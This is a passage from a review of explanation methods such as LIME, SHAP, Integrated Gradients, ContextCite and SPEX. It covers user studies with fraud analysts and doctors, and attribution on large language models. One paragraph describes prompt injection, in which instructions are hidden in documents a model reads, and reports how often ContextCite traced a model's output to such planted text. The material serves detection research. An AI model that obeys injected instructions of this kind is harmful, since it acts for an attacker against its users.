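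In the first task, which tested comprehension, participants studied explanations of the predictions for three apartments, then answered questions about how each feature would affect the prediction for two new ones. SHAP users scored 13.7 points on average and LIME users 11.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. SHAP users did better on an apartment that the network classified confidently, but not on one close to the boundary between classes.

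The participants were poor judges of their own understanding. Of the 20 the researchers asked, 15 found the second apartment easier, but none of those 15 answered the questions about it correctly.

Participants then had to predict the network's output for two apartments that it misclassified. This is a demanding test, because someone who correctly judges an apartment's price will get the network's prediction wrong. Participants later repeated the task with additional explanations of the network's mistakes and of counterfactual examples, which show what would lead to a different prediction.

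| Correct predictions | LIME users | SHAP users |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 20 of 48 | 15 of 44 |
| With the additional examples | 31 of 48 | 23 of 44 |

Random guessing among three classes would give about 16 and 15 correct predictions, so neither group did much better than chance on the first attempt. Both improved on the second, but some of the gain could have come from practice on the same questions. LIME users scored significantly higher than SHAP users on the second attempt under the researchers' points system, which also covered questions about individual features. The groups' correct predictions in the table did not differ significantly.

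The two methods confused people in different ways. LIME gave ranges such as "between 0.26 and 0.36", which people could use as thresholds for a new apartment, but the ranges varied between apartments of the same class. SHAP's plots changed scale from one apartment to the next, so a long bar could represent a tiny contribution.

The experiment had no control group without explanations, and all participants could see the apartments' feature values and the network's predictions. One LIME user reported always comparing the feature values instead of using the explanation. Participants may therefore have reached some of the correct answers without help from LIME or SHAP.

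### Data scientists who misread the plots

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists, the people these tools are made for, look for problems in a model that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. All 11 worked at a large technology company. Five used SHAP on a boosted-tree model, and six used a readable generalised additive model. The two models were about equally accurate.

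The researchers had built common problems into the task. For example, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made predicted income jump at 38. Only four of the 11 participants questioned this. One SHAP user ran a further check on the data and concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" SHAP had correctly shown what the model did, but the participant took that as evidence that the data were sound.

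On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as noticing. They still rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. Several said they trusted the tools partly because they were popular or publicly available.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. The table shows how well the respondents described the axis that gives each feature's score, with results for both tools combined.

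| Description of the axis | One prediction | One feature's effect | Overall importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the axis label | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Wrong | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

Many of the people who misunderstood the scores thought they were the model's predictions or the true answers. People who used the additive model read its plots more accurately than SHAP users read SHAP plots, and they found the task less demanding.

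About half the respondents saw plots with rearranged feature names, which made the least important features appear the most important. These people had less confidence in the model, but they were no less likely to consider it ready to use. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds of respondents rated it favourably for deployment. People with more machine-learning experience tended to give lower ratings.

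Kaur and colleagues found that many users trust plots they can't read. Their results also suggest that a readable model is easier to understand than SHAP, but the study didn't include LIME. It also had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show whether SHAP users would have found more or fewer problems with only the data and the model.

### Fraud analysts

The clearest test of how explanations affect decisions comes from Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) asked three professional fraud analysts to approve or reject real online purchases that the company's model had found hard to classify. The analysts first saw only the purchase details, then the details with the model's risk score, and finally both with an explanation listing six features. The explanations came from LIME, TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter, a package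 that uses the Saabas heuristic.

| Analysts saw | Purchases | Accuracy | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 200 | 62.0% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 44.6 |
| Also LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 50.3 |
| Also TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 43.0 |
| Also TreeSHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 45.7 |

The researchers write in the abstract that all three methods improved accuracy over the score alone. Average accuracy was higher with each method, but none of the improvements was statistically significant. The researchers chose a sample size to detect differences of 15 percentage points, so they could have missed a smaller real benefit. The analysts were most accurate without any help from the model.

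They were least likely to say that LIME helped them decide faster. Its explanations were repetitive, with one feature appearing in almost 90% of them. Across all the explanations, LIME used only 34 of the model's 111 features, while TreeSHAP used 89.

Half the purchases in this experiment were fraudulent, far more than the analysts would normally see. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated it with the same three analysts but with fraud in 15% of the purchases, the true rate among those reviewed. They increased the sample to 500 purchases per condition and let analysts refer suspicious cases to a senior colleague, as they do at work. As controls, they added explanations that listed random features and explanations that listed obviously irrelevant ones, such as the seconds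 in the time of purchase.

At a fraud rate of 15%, someone who approved every purchase would be right 85% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure. The researchers instead estimated how much of the possible revenue the merchant lost through mistakes. They assumed that approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300, including penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud. They assumed that rejecting a genuine $100 order costs $80 rather than $100, because some customers pay another way or come back later.

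| Analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Sure of their decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 12% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 24% |
| Also LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 36% |
| Also TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 33% |
| Also TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 27% |
| Also random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | similar to score alone |
| Also irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | similar to score alone |

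None of the explanations changed lost revenue by a statistically significant amount compared with the score alone. The score made the analysts much faster, but TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed them down again. Analysts felt more confident with real explanations than with fake ones, so they could tell the two apart, but this didn't improve their decisions.

The speed comparisons are less reliable because the analysts completed the conditions in sequence. TreeSHAP came first among the explanations and the fake ones came last, and by then the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations. There were only three analysts, so the results might also reflect their particular habits. This is still the strongest of these experiments because it measured real consequences and included both a score-only condition and fake explanations.

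In interviews afterwards, the analysts said the explanations did help direct their attention. They suggested using the explanations to rearrange the screen around the relevant details, so that they wouldn't have to scan the whole transaction. The list of features had instead given them more to read.

### Doctors

Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, tested IG with ten ophthalmologists. The doctors graded 1,796 retinal images from 1,612 patients for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes. They did this without assistance, with the model's grades alone, or with the grades and an IG heatmap. The model's grades were five scores showing the strength of evidence for its prediction, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Google Finds that AI Can Improve Ophthalmologist's Accuracy*.

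According to Ophthalmology 360, the doctors detected 79% of cases of moderate or worse disease without assistance, 88% with the grades, and 89% with both the grades and the heatmap, so nearly all the gain came from the grades. Adding the heatmap improved accuracy for patients with retinopathy but reduced it for those without, possibly because a heatmap can draw attention to harmless spots in a healthy eye. In most cases, the grades were as effective alone as with the heatmap.

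Both kinds of assistance made the doctors more confident but initially slower. *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, a review, notes that they became faster with experience. The time fell most with the heatmap, so a short trial could exaggerate how much it slows doctors down.

Without the grades-only condition, the rise from 79% to 89% could have looked like a success for IG. Amarasinghe and colleagues raise the same problem with Lundberg and colleagues' earlier study of oxygen warnings during surgery. Five anaesthetists assessed recorded operations with and without a system that combined predictions with SHAP explanations. They did better with the system, but nobody used the predictions alone, so SHAP's contribution is unknown.

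A good trial should also include cases where the model is wrong, because an explanation that makes doctors follow every prediction would look helpful if the model were always right. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, a more recent study of early retinopathy, deliberately included 15 images that the model had misclassified among the 60 in each task. The explanations came from a model designed to be interpretable, so the clinicians' performance is not evidence for or against IG.

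### Whether people do better with SHAP or IG than with LIME

These experiments give no good reason to think that SHAP or IG helps people more than LIME does. Three compared LIME and SHAP on tasks with real models. The fraud analysts' decisions were not significantly better with either, and the people predicting apartment prices did slightly better with LIME on one measure. The ophthalmologists used IG but not LIME. SHAP's clearest advantage was in matching crowd workers' ideas about how to divide credit, which is different from helping people with a task.

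Studies without human participants can't fill this gap. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) used simulated users on the fraud task. For fraudulent purchases, the features chosen by TreeSHAP (average score 2.15) and TreeInterpreter (2.21) matched the ones analysts considered important slightly better than LIME's did (2.05). But the uncertainty ranges overlapped, and analysts may gain little from a list of features they would have checked anyway.

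In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate explanations from SHAP, LIME and other methods for qualities such as clarity and usefulness. The model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.69. This could make it cheaper to find out which explanations people will like. However, the fraud analysts rated the information they received more highly when it included explanations, but did not make better decisions.

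The most encouraging results came from people judging or repairing a whole model, such as the students who noticed the snow and the workers who deleted irrelevant words. In the studies of fraud and eye disease, professionals judged individual cases and could already see the model's output, and explanations helped them little or not at all. Attributions may therefore be more useful to engineers than to the people who use a finished model. But the studies of whole models lacked suitable control groups, and the data scientists who did an engineer's job on the income model missed most of its problems.

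## Attribution on large language models

LIME, SHAP and IG all need changes to work on large language models. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a prompt with a few documents attached can contain thousands of them. The model outputs a sequence of tokens instead of a single score, and one word can reverse the meaning of another. People who use a commercial model through an online service usually can't compute its gradients.

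### Scoring an answer

For generated text, attribution methods usually divide up the log-probability of the answer the model has already given. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so the log-probability of an answer $R$ with tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$ is a sum:

$$\log p(R \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(r_i \mid \text{prompt}, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

If an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the answer has a probability of 0.36 and a log-probability of $-1.02$. If deleting a sentence from the prompt cuts the last token's probability to 0.05, the answer becomes a tenth as likely and its log-probability falls by 2.3. To explain only part of an answer, a method sums the log-probabilities of that part's tokens and leaves the earlier tokens in place.

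A drawback of this choice is that a deletion can make the original wording much less likely just by leading the model to state the same fact in different words.

### IG and Shapley values on a prompt

IG moves from a baseline to the input, but no text lies halfway between "key" and "keys". Software therefore blends embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, and adds up the attributions for the numbers in each token's list. The blended points generally don't match any real token, so the model wasn't trained on them. There is also no obvious neutral baseline, because the model may not treat a list of zeros or a padding token as "no word".

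The baseline can be a second prompt. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) pairs "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet" to study why a model continues with "are" instead of "is". This comparison is easy to interpret, but IG would give exactly 0 to every word the two prompts share, because those words match the baseline.

Shapley values don't require gradients, but they take many runs of the model. If a prompt has 1,000 words in 40 sentences, one explanation takes roughly this many:

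| Method | Sentences as features | Words as features |
|---|---|---|
| One random joining order | 40 | 1,000 |
| 100 random joining orders | 4,000 | 100,000 |
| Kernel SHAP, package default | 2,128 | 4,048 |

At the word level, Kernel SHAP's default amounts to only about four runs per word, so its estimates are likely to be noisy.

### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, found a much cheaper way to trace an answer to the documents in a prompt. Their method has four steps:

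1. Split the documents into sentences.
2. Make 32 or more copies of the prompt, deleting each sentence from each copy with a probability of one half.
3. Compute the probability $p$ of the original answer, or of one statement in it, for each copy.
4. Fit a linear model with the Lasso. Its coefficients are the attributions.

The fitted model is

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1 - p(v)} \approx b + \sum_j w_j v_j,$$

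where $v_j$ is 1 if the copy keeps sentence $j$ and 0 if not. The left side is the log-odds of the answer, which can take any value, while a line fitted to probabilities could predict impossible ones. If a sentence has a weight of 3, deleting it divides the odds of the answer by about 20.

In one example, 32 copies were enough for a context of 98 sentences about Antarctica. Two sentences got most of the credit, and the effect of deleting both was about the sum of the effects of deleting each alone. So few copies can suffice because most statements depend on only a handful of sentences. If $k$ of $d$ sentences matter, the number of copies needed grows in proportion to $k \log d$, so going from 100 sentences to 200 adds only about 15%.

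Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the method with several others on news summaries and two sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, using Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, two small open models. They deleted the one, three or five highest-ranked sentences and measured how far the log-probability fell. They also checked whether the attributions correctly ranked the effects of random deletions. With only 32 copies, ContextCite matched or beat every alternative:

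- **Attention**, the weights with which a model draws on earlier tokens, came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.
- **Gradient size** and gradient times input were both less accurate. The comparison didn't include IG.
- **Similarity of meaning** between a sentence and the answer was also less accurate.
- **Deleting one sentence at a time** finds the most influential single sentence by definition, but it takes a run per sentence, or about 166 for an average article in one of the datasets.

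The measures somewhat favour ContextCite, because it learns from the same kind of deletion that they use. They are still a reasonable test, because anyone who reads an attribution as "the answer depends on this sentence" expects the answer to change when the sentence is removed.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe ContextCite as roughly LIME with equal weights for all altered copies of the input. Equal weighting removes the kernel width, LIME's most arbitrary setting, but also removes the basis for calling the method local. They also tried the Kernel SHAP estimator in the shap package, but ContextCite consistently found sentences with larger effects, especially when there were few copies.

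When researchers wanted a method that needed little compute for long prompts, they returned to LIME's design and found that it worked better than SHAP's weighting. This complicates the account of LIME's displacement because it is evidence that LIME's design suits the problem better, but it doesn't show how many people use it.

### Checking answers and finding attacks

A sentence that caused a model's statement may not support it. If a model misreads a sentence, ContextCite should still point to that sentence, whereas a search for supporting evidence might find nothing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ContextCite to check answers by showing Llama-3-8B only the top-ranked sentences and asking whether its answer followed from them. The model separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than when it saw all the documents. Having the model answer again from those sentences also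 improved accuracy.

They also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document the model will read. They write that ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95% of the time, but their detailed results are more mixed. On Phi-3-mini, the rate was 90% for 20 handwritten attacks and 85% for 22 computer-generated ones. On Llama-3-8B, it was 99% for 91 successful attacks.

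When Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a lake, ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire rather than to the text planted as an attack. This apparent failure may have been a correct attribution, because the model refused to discuss that sentence even without the attack.

ContextCite can fail when a document repeats a fact. If ten sentences contain the same fact, a random copy lacks all ten only once in 1,024 times, so 32 copies probably won't show that the answer depends on it. Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of others, as when "he" comes to refer to a different person.

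Attribution can also fail when one statement follows from an earlier one. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence may get no attribution to the documents, because the first stays in place and already implies it. This could matter more for models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

Attributing an answer with 32 copies takes about 32 times as much computation as generating it. But the copies can run in parallel, the same runs can be used to attribute every statement in the answer, and a product could compute attributions only when a user asks for them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested these uses on datasets, not in a product. One company in Bhatt and colleagues' interviews did use attribution on text in its work, showing IG's results to moderators, but its model flagged reviews rather than writing answers.

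### Combinations of words

ContextCite predicted the effects of deletions less accurately when its features were words rather than sentences. An answer depends on a larger number of words than of sentences, and the words depend on each other. Kang, Butler and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", where methods that score words separately give positive credit to "fails".

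Suppose a model's sentiment score depends on two of the words, "never" and "fails", as shown in the table's second column. Averaging each word's contribution over the two orders in which they can be added gives "never" $+3.5$ and "fails" $+0.5$, although "fails" on its own lowers the score by 4.

| Words kept | Model's score | Sum of Shapley values | Best-fitting line |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | $-2.25$ |
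| "never" | $-1$ | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| "fails" | $-4$ | 0.5 | $-1.75$ |
| both | 4 | 4 | 1.75 |

The Shapley values match the model at the baseline and at the full input, as completeness requires, but they fit poorly in between. Their $R^2$ is $-0.24$, which is worse than predicting the average score every time. A linear fit that doesn't have to match the model at those two points has an $R^2$ of 0.38, which is still poor.

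Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, add terms for combinations. Let $a$ be $+1$ if the text keeps "never" and $-1$ if not, and let $b$ do the same for "fails". This formula then gives all four scores exactly:

$$-0.25 + 1.75a + 0.25b + 2.25ab$$

The largest coefficient belongs to the pair. But 1,000 words form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, far too many to measure separately. SPEX assumes that only a few combinations matter and searches for them in much the way a receiver decodes a noisy message:

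1. It masks words in patterns that sort all possible combinations into groups, so that the model's scores give only each group's total.
2. It repeats this with shifted patterns. If a group contains just one large term, each shift either reverses the total's sign or doesn't, depending on which words are in the term.
3. An error-correcting code, of a kind used in digital communication, converts the sequence of signs into a list of words despite the noise.
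4. It subtracts the terms it has found and searches the groups again.

On long inputs, SPEX predicted the effects of random masking up to 20% better than methods that score words separately, but it needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 features.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX. Butler and colleagues noticed that when a combination of words matters, the same combination with one word fewer usually matters too. Boosted trees learn this pattern well, so ProxySPEX fits them to the model's scores on randomly masked text and uses the trees to calculate which combinations matter. It predicted the model's output about 15% to 25% better than the Lasso.

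Improving on a linear model still takes many model runs. Butler and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 for a 256-word text. Even with that many runs, SPEX beat the Lasso at finding influential features on only one of four datasets, while ProxySPEX beat it on all four. Butler and colleagues also cite the earlier SPEX tests, in which SHAP's $R^2$ was below 0, as in the two-word example. Those tests put SHAP at a disadvantage, because random masking removes about half the words, while SHAP's values must add up to the effect of removing all of them.

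Scoring combinations of words can suggest more specific explanations than scoring words individually. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time when asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever. SHAP attributed the error to the two appearances of "trolley". SPEX found that the combination of both appearances with "pulling" and "lever" contributed to the error, which suggests that the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle. Rewording the puzzle without those terms would have tested this explanation.

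A full SPEX or ProxySPEX explanation is much harder to read than one number per word, because it can need about 200 terms to stay accurate. The language models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

### Finding circuits inside a model

The features can also be parts of the model itself. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in Llama-3.1-8B. They switched off random sets of heads and recorded the model's accuracy on history questions. Removing the heads that ProxySPEX ranked as least important left the model more accurate than removing those that the Lasso ranked as least important.

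Hanna and colleagues used IG to find circuits, which are small sets of a model's components and connections that are enough to reproduce its behaviour on one task. Activation patching is the direct way to test a connection. Researchers run the model on "The keys on the cabinet", replace the signal on that connection with the one from "The key on the cabinet", and check whether the model still prefers "are". Each connection needs its own test, and GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, has 32,491 connections.

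A faster method, edge attribution patching, estimates all these effects from a single gradient. It multiplies the difference between the two signals by the slope of the output, so it fails where the output is flat. IG was designed to solve this problem, so Hanna and colleagues averaged the slopes over five blends of the two prompts' embeddings.

They tested the circuits by replacing every signal outside them with signals from the altered prompts. A faithful circuit should preserve the model's original behaviour. On all six tasks, IG's circuits did at least as well as the single-gradient ones. On subject-verb agreement, the single-gradient method found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 connections. But on a task that asks who received an object, activation patching, which changes the signals directly, quickly recovered more than 80% of the model's performance, while both gradient methods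 levelled off at about 60%. IG is therefore a useful shortcut here, but it can't fully replace activation patching.

### Attributions to learned concepts

A single signal inside a language model often has no clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's internal signals as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Many of these entries, called latents, correspond to recognisable concepts.

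Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested SHAP and IG on latents. They used GPT-2 small, sentences from film reviews and a dictionary of 32,768 latents. They first trained two probes, small classifiers that predict a review's sentiment from the latents. The linear probe was right 76% of the time, and the other, a small neural network, was right 74% of the time.

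The researchers computed each latent's average attribution to the probe's prediction over 2,000 sentences. They then strengthened 116 of the latents one at a time and measured how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The table shows how well the attributions' ranking matched the size and direction of these effects.

| Probe and method | Correlation with size | Correlation with direction |
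|---|---|---|
| Linear: SHAP and IG (identical) | 0.26 | $-0.05$ |
| Linear: the probe's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Neural: SHAP | 0.28 | $-0.16$ |
| Neural: IG | 0.28 | $-0.05$ |
| Neural: gradient times input | 0.20 | $-0.03$ |

Only the four correlations above 0.25 were statistically significant. On the neural probe, the three attribution methods agreed much more closely with each other, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, so their agreement was poor evidence that they were right about GPT-2.

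SHAP's failure on direction is less damaging than it looks, because it comes partly from averaging across sentences. For the linear probe, a latent's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its activation and its background average. The background sentences came from the same collection as the test sentences, so these differences mostly cancel when averaged, and the sign of the average is largely chance. SHAP did better on direction in individual sentences, but its average correlation among active latents was still only 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural one.

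Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited 100 sentences in each of two ways and checked whether attributions identified the latents that had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP scored 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the only emotional word, SHAP scored 0.52. They suggest that a deletion changes many latents slightly, which makes each change hard to detect.

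The attributions explain the probe, but the interventions measure GPT-2. If the probe relies on a latent that GPT-2 doesn't use, a faithful attribution would count as an error. Attributing GPT-2's own preference for "wonderful" over "awful" to the latents would avoid this mismatch, much as the circuit study attributed the model's own output to its connections.
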